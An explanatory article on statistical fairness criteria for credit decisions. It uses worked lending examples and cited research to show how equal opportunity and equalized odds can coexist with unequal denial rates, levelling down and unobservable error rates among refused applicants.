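# Why equal opportunity and equalized odds can hide what happens to subgroups: error-rate parity, denial rates and access to credit

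## What do equal opportunity and equalized odds measure?

Equal opportunity and equalized odds are statistical criteria for judging whether a decision system treats groups of people fairly, based on the mistakes it makes about each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed them in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* for systems that learn from past data. Researchers have since applied them to hiring, school admission and above all lending, where a bank uses a computed score to decide who gets a loan. A lender can satisfy either criterion and still refuse one group far more often than another. How this happens depends on which people each criterion counts.

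### One decision, four results

A lender that relies on a score usually estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and approves everyone above a cutoff. Some people above the cutoff will default and some below it would have repaid, so each application ends in one of four ways. The table shows these outcomes for an invented lender with 1,000 applicants from a single group. From here on, "creditworthy" means that the applicant would repay the loan if the lender granted it.

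| | Creditworthy | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 720 (approved and repays) | 60 (approved and defaults) | 780 |
| Refused | 80 (refused though creditworthy) | 140 (refused, would have defaulted) | 220 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from these cells. They differ mainly in their denominators.

| Rate | Whom it counts | Out of whom | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
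| Repayment base rate | Creditworthy applicants | All applicants | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Denial rate | Refused applicants | All applicants | 220 / 1,000 = 22% |
| False denial rate | Refused creditworthy applicants | All creditworthy applicants | 80 / 800 = 10% |
| False approval rate | Approved applicants who default | All applicants who would default | 60 / 200 = 30% |

If the lender tightens its rules to refuse all 200 people who would default, and its decisions about everyone else stay the same, the denial rate rises from 22% to 28%. The false denial rate stays at 10% because its denominator excludes people who would default.

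Of the four rates, only the denial rate can be calculated from a lender's application records alone. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses more than 30 million US home purchase applications from 2018 to 2024. In 2024, lenders denied over 526,000 of that year's applications, about one in six. Nobody can tell from these records how many of the denied applicants were creditworthy, because a loan that was never made has no repayment history.

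### A warning about the word "positive"

Writers on credit disagree about which outcome to call "positive" and which "negative", so the same error can have opposite names. This report treats repayment as the positive outcome, as *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) does, so a false negative is a false denial and a false positive is a false approval. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, do the reverse and use "false positives" for qualified applicants whom the lender turns down. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a consumer-finance law article, gives the reason for the reversed usage in a footnote. A default model estimates the chance that a person will default, so default is the positive outcome even though it is bad for the borrower.

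The swap is still common. The credit experiment in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) weights false negatives four times as heavily as false positives, because a false negative there is a delinquent borrower the model missed. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) applies equal opportunity to actual defaults, comparing how reliably a model detects defaulters at different income levels. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), on school systems that flag struggling students, tells readers to "transpose" if they are used to the other convention.

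Whether a model satisfies equal opportunity can depend on which outcome is coded as positive, because the criterion covers only the positive class. If that class is default, two groups pass when the lender catches the same share of defaulters in each, and the result doesn't measure how often creditworthy people were turned away. Equalized odds covers both classes, so its result is the same whichever outcome is coded as positive. The same is true of a comparison of denial rates. Readers therefore need to know what a credit model predicts before they can interpret a claim that it "satisfies equal opportunity."

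### The three criteria

Y is 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not. D is 1 if the lender approves the applicant and 0 if it refuses. A is the applicant's group, either a or b. Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the share of creditworthy applicants in group a whom the lender approves.

**Equal opportunity** holds when

Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

Equal opportunity requires that creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval in both groups. This chance, the true-positive rate, equals one minus the false denial rate, so equal opportunity also requires equal false denial rates.

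**Equalized odds** keeps that condition and adds a second:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b).

Equalized odds also requires that applicants who would default have the same chance of approval in both groups. The two groups then have the same false denial rate and the same false approval rate.

**Demographic parity**, or statistical parity, drops repayment from the comparison:

Pr(D = 1 | A = a) = Pr(D = 1 | A = b).

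Approval rates, and so denial rates, are equal. According to *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, reviews of fairness in credit decisions tend to compare these rates.

According to *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), fairness criteria differ in what they require to be equal and for whom. Demographic parity equalizes approval rates among all applicants, while equal opportunity equalizes them only among applicants who would repay. Textbooks classify demographic parity under "independence", and equal opportunity and equalized odds under "separation". *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) discusses both families alongside a third, "sufficiency", which compares across groups how often people with the same score or decision repay.

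None of the three criteria measures whether a lender decides well. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom do. In both groups, the bank selects 30% of those who repay and 30% of those who do not. Each group therefore has a false denial rate of 70%, a false approval rate of 30% and a denial rate of 70%, so the bank meets all three criteria even though its selection is no better than random. When a score does separate those who repay from those who default, and repayment rates differ between groups, equal error rates generally lead to unequal denial rates.

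### What Hardt, Price and Srebro were after

In 2016 demographic parity was a common definition of non-discrimination, but Hardt and colleagues objected to it for two reasons. First, a lender can achieve it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. They thought this could happen without ill will, when a lender has little past data on a group and chooses among its members more or less at random. Second, if default is more common in one group, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who will repay.

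A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, since its error rates are zero in every group. Equal opportunity is a looser version for cases where one outcome is clearly desirable. It requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to, and places no condition on those who would default.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" also argues that equal opportunity improves lenders' incentives. A lender that seeks only profit may not find it worthwhile to score a small group accurately, so creditworthy members it cannot identify are denied loans. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to lower that group's cutoff until its creditworthy members are approved as often as everyone else's, and it has to bear the extra defaults itself. Better data would cost the lender less than those defaults. The requirement therefore moves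 what the paper calls the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker, who can reduce it.

The method they proposed changes only the decision rule, not the scoring model. Equal opportunity needs just one cutoff per group. Lowering a cutoff raises that group's true-positive rate, so the lender can adjust the cutoffs until the rates match. Equalized odds is harder to achieve because each cutoff determines both the true-positive and false-positive rates, and both must match across groups. If single cutoffs can't achieve this at an acceptable cost, the lender approves everyone above an upper cutoff, refuses everyone below a lower one, and decides at random for those in between.

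They tried this on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute and an imagined lender who makes money on any applicant with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. With a single cutoff for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed the pattern. The price to the lender varied a good deal:

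| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender more than equal opportunity because it prevents the lender from using the score's greater accuracy for white applicants. The lender can be no more accurate for any group than it is for the group whose repayment it predicts worst, so it lends more cautiously. This makes loans slightly harder to get for creditworthy people of all races.

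Both criteria need a trustworthy record of who repaid, and Hardt and colleagues conceded that such a record may be missing, unreliable or biased. In their case study, a person counted as a defaulter after falling 90 days behind on *any* account in the following 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans, 18% of people met that definition, while the chance of default on an individual new loan was only about 2%. "Creditworthy" in their data therefore meant something stricter than "would repay this loan". Kumar and colleagues add that creditworthiness itself is not observable, so lenders use some recorded event in its place. They argue that if past discrimination shaped the record, equal error rates measured against it do not imply fairness with respect to actual creditworthiness.

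Another limit is that both criteria depend only on the joint statistics of group, outcome and score, a property that "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" calls "oblivious". The paper shows what this can hide by constructing two cases with identical statistics. In one, the most accurate score combines an applicant's financial activity with group membership, or with a stand-in such as the languages spoken at home, which looks like profiling. In the other, the most accurate score uses only wealth, which bears directly on repayment and happens to differ between groups. Any oblivious test must give both cases the same result, though many people would judge them differently. The paper concludes that satisfying or violating the criteria does not prove whether a score is fair. It offers them as a way to find and measure concerns that deserve a closer look.

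### From error rates to material outcomes

Error rates describe decisions, while material outcomes are what happens to people: whether they get a loan, how large it is and what it costs, whether they default, and how their later credit and wealth are affected. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) describe a chain from predictions to decisions to benefits and harms, and argue that fairness measured at the start of the chain need not hold at its end. A refusal may do more damage to someone with no other source of money than to someone with savings or helpful relatives, so groups with equal true-positive rates can still end up with unequal benefits.

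Gupta and colleagues illustrated this with a German credit dataset. They took the lending rules that offered the best available combinations of accuracy and equal opportunity, and recalculated the lender's profit and the applicants' welfare. Those rules produced only a small and often inferior part of the range of profit and welfare that other rules could achieve. But Gupta and colleagues do not regard the error-rate criteria as mistaken, and their own framework yields those criteria under certain assumptions about who gains and loses from a decision.

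Those assumptions are easiest to see as costs. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, assign a cost to the applicant in each of the four cells. With a cost of 1 for every refusal, the table looks like this:

| Every refusal costs | Creditworthy | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0 | 0 |
| Refused | 1 | 1 |

For the invented lender above, 220 refusals among 1,000 applicants give an average cost of 0.22, which is the denial rate. Equal average costs across groups are therefore the same thing as demographic parity. The alternative is to charge only for the refusal of someone who would have repaid:

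| Only refusing the creditworthy costs | Creditworthy | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0 | 0 |
| Refused | 1 | 0 |

Now only the 80 refusals of creditworthy applicants count. The other 140 don't affect the sum, and neither would a larger number of them. The average cost over the 800 creditworthy applicants is 0.10, which is the false denial rate. Equal opportunity requires this rate to be the same across groups. Valdrighi and colleagues instead average over the whole group of 1,000, which gives 0.08. They note that making this average equal across groups is only a variant of equal opportunity. The two measures can give different results when base rates differ. A second group of 1,000, with 400 creditworthy members of whom 40 are refused, has the same false denial rate of 0.10, but its average cost over the whole group is 0.04.

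The zero in the lower right cell is defensible because a refusal can spare a person a debt they could not have carried, but that person also goes without whatever the loan was for. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) explain that a lender who adopts equal opportunity between men and women assumes that a loan benefits every recipient equally, that only people who repay have a claim to that benefit, and that the consequences for everyone else may be ignored. They consider each assumption open to dispute, noting that a loan may not be purely a benefit to a person who cannot repay it and asking whether it is morally acceptable to ignore what happens to defaulters.

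Equalized odds also includes applicants who would default in the comparison, but it does not specify what a loan is worth to them, or even whether it helps or harms them. In the framework of Baumann and colleagues, the criterion assumes only that approval and refusal differ in value for these applicants, and that the difference is the same in each group.

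## How can denial rates differ when error rates are equal?

Equalized odds requires equal error rates across groups, but the groups can still differ in their share of creditworthy applicants. If a larger share of one group would default, the lender denies a larger share of that group, even with identical error rates.

### The arithmetic of a denial rate

Write p for a group's repayment base rate, TPR for the share of its creditworthy applicants whom the lender approves, and FPR for its false approval rate. The lender then approves a fraction p·TPR of the group who will repay and a fraction (1 − p)·FPR who will default. It refuses everyone else:

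Denial rate = 1 − [p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR]

For the invented lender in the previous section, p was 0.8, TPR was 0.9 and FPR was 0.3. The formula gives 1 − (0.72 + 0.06) = 0.22, which matches the 220 refusals among 1,000 applicants.

Now take two groups, A and B, with different base rates but the same TPR and FPR. Subtracting one denial rate from the other leaves

Denial rate of B − denial rate of A = (pA − pB)(TPR − FPR)

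The term pA − pB is the difference between the two groups' repayment base rates. The term TPR − FPR measures how well the lender's decisions separate creditworthy applicants from the rest. It is 0 if the lender decides by tossing a coin and 1 if the lender never makes a mistake. The denial gap disappears only if one of these terms is zero, that is, if the groups repay at the same rate or the lender's decisions carry no information about repayment.

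Bargh and colleagues prove the same condition. Their hypothetical bank selects at random. If it instead selected 70% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in each group, it would select 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young ones.

### Two groups, the same error rates

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, 90% of group A and 70% of group B would repay, and the lender has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 for both groups.

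| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy, approved | 810 | 630 |
| Creditworthy, refused | 90 | 70 |
| Would default, approved | 30 | 90 |
| Would default, refused | 70 | 210 |
| False denial rate | 10% | 10% |
| False approval rate | 30% | 30% |
| **Denial rate** | **16%** | **28%** |
| **Defaults among approved borrowers** | **3.6%** | **12.5%** |

The lender satisfies equalized odds exactly, yet it refuses group B 1.75 times as often as group A. The gap of 12 percentage points is the difference in base rates, 0.2, multiplied by TPR − FPR, 0.6. The lender refuses 120 more applicants from B than from A, because it refuses 140 more who would have defaulted and 20 fewer who were creditworthy.

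A refusal is also weaker evidence in group A that the applicant would have defaulted. More than half of the people refused in group A (90 of 160) would have repaid, compared with a quarter in group B (70 of 280).

Approved borrowers in group B also default three and a half times as often as those in group A, because equal error rates usually require a lender to accept more risk in the group with the lower repayment rate. Suppose that applicants' files are equally informative in both groups, and that the lender approves applicants unless their file is more than 2.25 times as common among defaulters as among repayers. In group A, where the odds of repayment start at 9 to 1, an applicant exactly at that limit has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of repaying. In group B, where the odds start at 7 to 3, an applicant with the same file has about a 51% chance. Using the same limit for both groups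 equalizes their error rates but sets a different cutoff on the chance of repayment in each. An applicant with a 65% chance of repaying would get a loan in group B but not in group A.

This puts equalized odds in conflict with another criterion, conditional demographic parity. Grazioso and colleagues define it for loans as requiring that men and women with identical credit scores have the same chance of approval, even if their overall approval rates differ. A lender that applies a single score cutoff to everyone meets this requirement, but one that sets different cutoffs for men and women to equalize error rates does not.

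### Equal opportunity allows a wider gap

Equal opportunity covers only creditworthy applicants, so a lender can approve the others at different rates in each group and still comply. If the TPR stays at 0.9 in both groups, but the lender approves half of the applicants in A who would default and a tenth of those in B, it approves 860 applicants from A (810 + 50) and 660 from B (630 + 30). The denial rates are then 14% and 34%, and the gap grows from 12 points to 20.

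Part of that gap is not due to differences in how often each group repays. If 80% of both groups were creditworthy, these same error rates would produce denial rates of 18% for A and 26% for B. The lender would be more lenient with risky applicants from A than with those from B, which a test of equalized odds would detect but a test of equal opportunity could not.

A lender can use the same freedom to close the gap. To approve 840 people from each group at a TPR of 0.9, it would have to approve 210 of the 300 applicants in B who would default, so a quarter of its borrowers in B would default. Bargh and colleagues give a milder case, in which the bank selects 30% of each age group and 70% of those who repay in each. To do this, it selects 10% of the experienced workers who do not repay on time and about 26% of the young workers who do not. Demographic parity and equal opportunity are therefore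 compatible when base rates differ, but meeting both leaves the groups with unequal false approval rates.

### Equal error rates can be good or bad

A parity requirement makes error rates equal across groups but does not set how high or low those rates should be. The six lenders below all satisfy equalized odds for the same two groups, which have base rates of 90% and 70%.

| Lender | TPR | FPR | Denial rate, A | Denial rate, B | Gap in points |
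|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| Main example | 0.9 | 0.3 | 16% | 28% | 12 |
| More cautious | 0.5 | 0.1 | 54% | 62% | 8 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Refuses everyone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Approves everyone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The cautious lender has a smaller denial gap than the lender in the main example, but it refuses half of the creditworthy applicants in each group instead of a tenth. The lender that makes no mistakes has the widest gap, equal to the difference in base rates between the groups. A shrinking denial gap can therefore mean that a lender has become less accurate or has stopped lending.

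A lender could move from the main example to the cautious row by raising the cutoff, without changing its scoring model. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, object to parity measures in credit partly for this reason. The results of such measures depend on the decision rule as well as the model, and the rule may reflect the lender's appetite for risk, the design of the product or the state of the market. If any of these changes, the same scores can look more or less fair.

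### The levelling-down objection

The cautious lender narrows the main example's gap by a third. It does this by refusing 360 more creditworthy people in A and 280 more in B, and nobody gains a loan. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that many fairness methods close gaps by making every group worse off, or by lowering the better-served groups to the level of the worst-served. They say researchers rarely report the measurements needed to justify this. They propose requiring an acceptable minimum rate for each group instead of equal rates.

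The term comes from moral philosophy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces the objection to Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp, who argued against egalitarianism that reducing inequality is not desirable if it only brings the better-off down to the position of the worse-off.

Meta's ad delivery is a practical example of levelling down. A legal settlement required Meta to reduce differences between groups in who sees certain advertisements, including ads for opportunities. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the opportunity ads. The settlement's metrics do not prevent this, and the paper recommends that future regulation address levelling down explicitly.

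Defenders of parity can answer that no lender applies a parity constraint by itself. In the method of Hardt and colleagues, the lender maximizes profit subject to the constraint, so it would not refuse everyone, because it would then earn nothing. Smaller increases in denials are still possible. In their credit-score study, equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for creditworthy people of every race.

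A more direct answer is to add a floor. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests requiring equality between groups only if no group ends up worse off than it would be without any fairness requirement. The cautious lender would fail that test if the main example were the baseline. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, implements the kind of minimum rates Mittelstadt and colleagues want. Its user can require a model to reach a TPR of at least 0.7 in every group, with or without a parity constraint. A TPR floor of 0.8 for credit would exclude the cautious lender and admit the one in the main example, whose 12-point denial gap would remain. Floors protect people from error rates that are equal but bad, but they do not make denial rates equal.

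Floors also require resources. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) explains that a decision maker who wants to avoid harmful refusals can't simply select everyone, because resources are usually limited. It separates levelling down that a fairness method causes from levelling down that scarcity makes unavoidable. The lender in the main example makes 1,560 loans. If it has money for only that many, it can equalize approvals only by moving 60 loans from A to B. With more money, it could make 120 extra loans in B and keep A's approvals unchanged.

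Replacing equality with another principle does not remove the danger either. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* considers "maximin" rules, which aim to raise the position of the worst-off group, and "sufficiency" rules, which aim to bring every group up to a threshold. Both can still leave individuals worse off when they are applied to group averages. The worst-off people may lose even when the worst-off group gains on average.

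Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, offer a stranger example, with an invented population and a criterion based on benefit instead of error rates. A positive decision is worth +1 to a person who turns out well and −1 to one who does not, which in lending would mean that a loan helps borrowers who repay and harms those who default. Wilms and Heitz looked for the decision rule that was best for the decision maker at each level of equality in average benefit. Partway toward equality, the optimal rule approved everyone in one of the groups, including people almost certain to fail, because those harmful approvals pull the group's average benefit down toward the other group's. Closer to full equality, the optimal rule rejected that group's best candidates and approved its worst. This cannot happen when the criterion is equal approval rates, because the optimal rule then always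 favors people with a higher chance of success.

Another reply, from philosophy, accepts the arithmetic. Some egalitarians object to inequality because of the wrong that produced it, not because they think equality is good in itself. They can condemn a lender for making more mistakes about one group without believing that the world would be better if the lender made more mistakes about everyone.

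### What happened when a parity tool was applied to eight datasets

How much levelling down occurs in practice is an empirical question. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested the ThresholdOptimizer, a widely available tool in the open-source package Fairlearn. It sets group-specific cutoffs, following Hardt and colleagues. The eight evaluations covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer credit, farm loans, health care and schooling, and drew on seven independent sources because two used the same law school data.

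With a demographic parity constraint, the tool narrowed the gap between the most and least favored groups in 9 of the 14 cases where that gap had exceeded 20 percentage points. Where the gap had been under 5 points, it widened in 3 of 4 cases, all four of which were lending models. Results under an equalized odds constraint were also mixed. The largest difference in error rates fell from 0.528 to 0.007 for one law school model but rose from 0.073 to 0.177 for one farm-loan model.

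Some of the failures came from how Narla measured the gap. In the data on COMPAS, which predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, one racial group had a single member in the test set and another had seven. Groups that small can produce enormous gaps by chance. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 test records, the tool for imposing parity succeeded in 13 of the 14 high-gap cases. The last failure disappeared when the cutoffs were fitted on data the model had not seen. The farm-loan results did not depend on such small samples, and they suggest that imposing parity on a model with almost no gap can create one.

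The Lending Club evaluation shows why a single measure of parity can mislead. Lending Club was an online lender, and the data cover loans that borrowers either paid off or defaulted on. Narla compared borrowers by income quartile, using models that predict default, so that being flagged is the bad result. These are the figures for one of the two models, before and after the parity constraint:

| | Before | After |
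|---|---|---|
| Lowest quartile's flag rate divided by the highest's | 2.778 | 0.973 |
| Largest gap between any two quartiles | 2.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Share of borrowers flagged | under 4% | about 40% in every quartile |

The tool removed a nearly threefold disparity against poorer borrowers when measured as a ratio, but the gap in percentage points barely changed. That gap was only 2.4 points to begin with, because the original model flagged hardly anyone. Afterward, all borrowers, including those with low incomes, were far more likely to be flagged. The model now predicted default for twice as many people as the 20% who actually defaulted, so a lender that refused everyone flagged would have reached near-parity by turning away two-fifths of its customers. In the farm loans, partnerships and corporations also reached near-equal flag rates as predicted defaults rose from about 2% to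 between 16% and 19%, against an actual rate of 5%.

These jumps could come from the parity constraint, from a change in how the cutoffs were chosen, or from both. Before the intervention, the models used their ordinary cutoff. The tool chose new cutoffs to maximize "balanced accuracy", which gives defaulters as a class the same weight as repayers. When only a fifth of borrowers default, that goal alone leads a model to flag many more people. Narla did not run the models with balanced accuracy and no parity constraint, so the results don't show how much of the rise to 40% each change caused. The comparison does show that predicted defaults can rise drastically for every group even when the ratio is nearly perfect.

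### What is mathematically impossible

Denial rates are not the only thing that must differ when error rates match. In the main example, 96.4% of approved borrowers in A repay and only 87.5% in B. This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV, and it follows from the four cells of the table that

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, the formula gives them different FPRs. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that PPV, the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate cannot all be equal across groups unless the base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect. The formula also allows all three to be equal if the lender never approves anyone who would default, even if it refuses some creditworthy people.

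The result grew out of a dispute over COMPAS. Its maker, Northpointe, defended it by arguing that its predictions were equally reliable for Black and white defendants. The journalists who investigated it showed that Black defendants were more likely to be wrongly labeled high-risk. Chouldechova's proof shows that both could be right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates this with two simulated groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. The underlying signal is equally informative about both groups, and the score means the same thing in both, but the false-positive rate is higher in the group with the 50% base rate.

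Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem in 2016 about scores, before anyone applies a cutoff. In credit terms, it concerns three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group, so that among applicants given an 80% chance of repaying, 80% repay.
- Creditworthy applicants have the same average score in each group.
- Applicants who would default have the same average score in each group.

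All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

Neither theorem covers denial rates, but a condition that Bargh and colleagues analyze does. Under that condition, equalized odds and demographic parity are compatible only if base rates are equal or selection is random. Perfect prediction is an exception to both theorems but not to this condition, since a lender that makes no mistakes still denies 10% of group A and 30% of group B.

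Moving closer to one of the three results can move a lender further from another. Suppose the lender in the main example wants approved borrowers in B to default no more often than those in A, while keeping the TPR at 0.9. It must cut its false approval rate in B from 30% to about 8%, which raises B's denial rate from 28% to about 35% and widens the gap in denial rates from 12 percentage points to nearly 19.

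Bargh and colleagues note that when auditors have no data on outcomes and can compare only selection rates, those rates cannot prove whether error rates are equal. They recommend that auditors at least estimate whether base rates differ before interpreting equal or unequal selection rates.

### The case for allowing the gap

A defender of equalized odds can accept all of this and still deny that it counts against the criterion, because Hardt and colleagues designed their criteria to permit denial gaps that come from base rates. In both groups of the main example, a creditworthy person has a 10% chance of refusal and a person who would default has a 70% chance. Group B has a higher denial rate only because a larger share of its members would default.

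Equalizing the denial rates could also harm people whom the lender now treats correctly. If the lender raised A's denial rate to 28% by refusing another 120 creditworthy applicants, it would satisfy demographic parity, but its false denial rate would be 23% in A and 10% in B. Grazioso and colleagues make the same point with a classifier whose severe discrimination against women is revealed only by equalized odds. Error-rate criteria also suit the economics of lending, where a default usually costs more than a missed customer. According to Atif and Giudici, *Fairness in Credit Scoring* considered these criteria particularly relevant to credit because they account for both kinds of mistake.

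*Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) disputes the defense using welfare economics. It compares what each parity criterion requires with the selections that would do the most good if benefits to worse-off people counted for more. It concludes that equalized odds reflects no concern for fairness beyond accuracy, and so is unsuitable as a fairness criterion in that setting. "Proportional fairness", the most widely defended way of weighting the benefits, often requires higher selection rates in the protected group than in the rest of the population, which goes further than demographic parity. This conclusion depends on selection being good for the people selected. If selection harms some members of the protected group, as a loan may harm a borrower who defaults, parity corresponds to a stronger concern for the worse-off.

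The defender's argument explains where the gap comes from. Whether the gap is just depends partly on why the base rates differ, which cannot be learned from error rates. The argument also holds only if the base rates are correct, as the main example assumes. A real lender with the same applicants would see that 3.6% of its borrowers in A and 12.5% of those in B defaulted, but it would have no repayment records for the 160 people it refused in A and the 280 it refused in B.

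## Can anyone know the error rate among people who were refused?

In the two-group example, 90 of the people refused in A and 70 of those refused in B were creditworthy. We know this only because the example is invented. A real lender learns about repayment only by lending, so it could not count the creditworthy people it refused, and the false denial rate depends on that count. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because a lender's past decisions determine which outcomes, or "labels", appear in its data.

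### Why approved borrowers show no gap

If an auditor leaves out refused applicants and uses only completed loans, the true-positive rate is 100% in both groups, because the lender approved all 810 people in A and all 630 in B who borrowed and repaid. It would still be 100% if the lender had turned away nine-tenths of the creditworthy people in B. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the equal-opportunity gap among approved applicants is always zero. The false approval rate can't reveal a difference between the groups either, since the lender approved everyone who defaulted on one of its loans.

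The error matters most when software is designed to minimize the measured gap. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants had credit scores modeled on real ones. Three methods designed to limit the equal-opportunity gap measured it on approved applicants and left true gaps of 30, 37 and 41 percentage points. A method that optimized only for profit left a gap of 38 points.

### What the records can establish

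Let R be the number of borrowers who repaid, N the number of refused applicants, and x the unknown share of those refused who would have repaid. Then

TPR = R / (R + xN)

The TPR is 100% if nobody among the refused would have repaid (x = 0) and lowest if all of them would have (x = 1). That minimum is 810 / 970, or 83.5%, for group A and 630 / 910, or 69.2%, for group B. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the records whether the lender satisfies equal opportunity. The TPR could be almost 31 points higher in A or more than 16 points higher in B.

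Equal opportunity holds in this example only if refused applicants in B were four-ninths as likely to be creditworthy as those in A, which is the ratio between the invented figures of 25% and 56.25%. An auditor who assumed that the same share of refused applicants was creditworthy in both groups, say 40%, would calculate TPRs of 92.7% for A and 84.9% for B and report a violation that does not exist.

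The repayment base rates are uncertain too. The rate could be anywhere from 81% to 97% in A and from 63% to 91% in B. Because these ranges overlap, a lender that attributes a denial gap to different base rates cannot prove from these records that the base rates differ.

Real lenders often refuse a much larger share of applicants, which widens the range. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyzes 9,780 consumer-credit applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and saw 169 of them default. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses Lending Club's 2012 records, with 53,367 loans, 8,644 defaults and 337,277 rejections. The same formula applied to those counts gives the following limits:

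| Records | Repaid | Refused | Lowest possible TPR | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 810 | 160 | 83.5% | 100% |
| Group B | 630 | 280 | 69.2% | 100% |
| German bank | 3,831 | 5,780 | 39.9% | 100% |
| Lending Club, 2012 | 44,723 | 337,277 | 11.7% | 100% |

The extremes are unlikely, since surely some refused applicants would repay and others would default. Narrowing the range requires either an assumption about these applicants or new information about them.

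### Testing a new rule on old borrowers

A lender that wants to replace its scoring model can test the new rule on past borrowers. Here the TPR can be below 100%, because the new rule may reject people the old one approved. The lender can then set a cutoff for each group so that the rates match, as Hardt and colleagues propose, but they will match only among people the old rule approved.

Suppose creditworthy applicants in groups A and B have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the old lender approved applicants above 20 in A but only above 50 in B. The new lender wants 90% of past repayers in each group to pass, so it sets the cutoff at 28 in A and 55 in B. Among all creditworthy applicants, 72% in A now pass and 45% in B. The lender measures no gap, but the true gap is 27 points, to the disadvantage of B, the group the old lender held to a higher cutoff.

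In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) call the unfairness that remains after such an adjustment "residual unfairness". They prove that it arises when past decisions gave creditworthy members of one group more benefit of the doubt than those of another, and they show how large that difference must be. In their simulated loan market, past approvals depended on applicants' number of bank accounts and record of late payments. Cutoffs that equalized the groups' TPRs among past borrowers, at any level from 58% to 95%, left the disadvantaged group with a lower TPR among all applicants.

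Kallus and Zhou's test on real data used records from New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police recorded outcomes only for the pedestrians they stopped. They trained a model on those records to predict who was carrying a weapon, then adjusted it so that it wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population, the rate was still 11% for white people but 14% to 15% for Black people and 20% for white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that, within a precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resembled those they didn't stop.

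### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice known as reject inference. In its simplest form, the lender fits a model to the loans it made, uses the model to predict repayment for the people it refused, and then treats the predictions as outcomes. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, state the two assumptions behind it:

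- Among applicants with the same recorded details, those who got a loan and those who did not are equally likely to repay.
- Every kind of applicant has some chance of getting a loan.

The first assumption fails if a loan officer reacts to something that is missing from the file. It can also fail if applicants with better offers elsewhere turn the loan down, because those applicants may be safer borrowers. The second assumption fails whenever a lender has a firm minimum score. In the Lending Club records, 46% of applications had scores below 660, and none of them led to a loan. A model can still make predictions for those applicants, but the data contain no outcomes to check them against.

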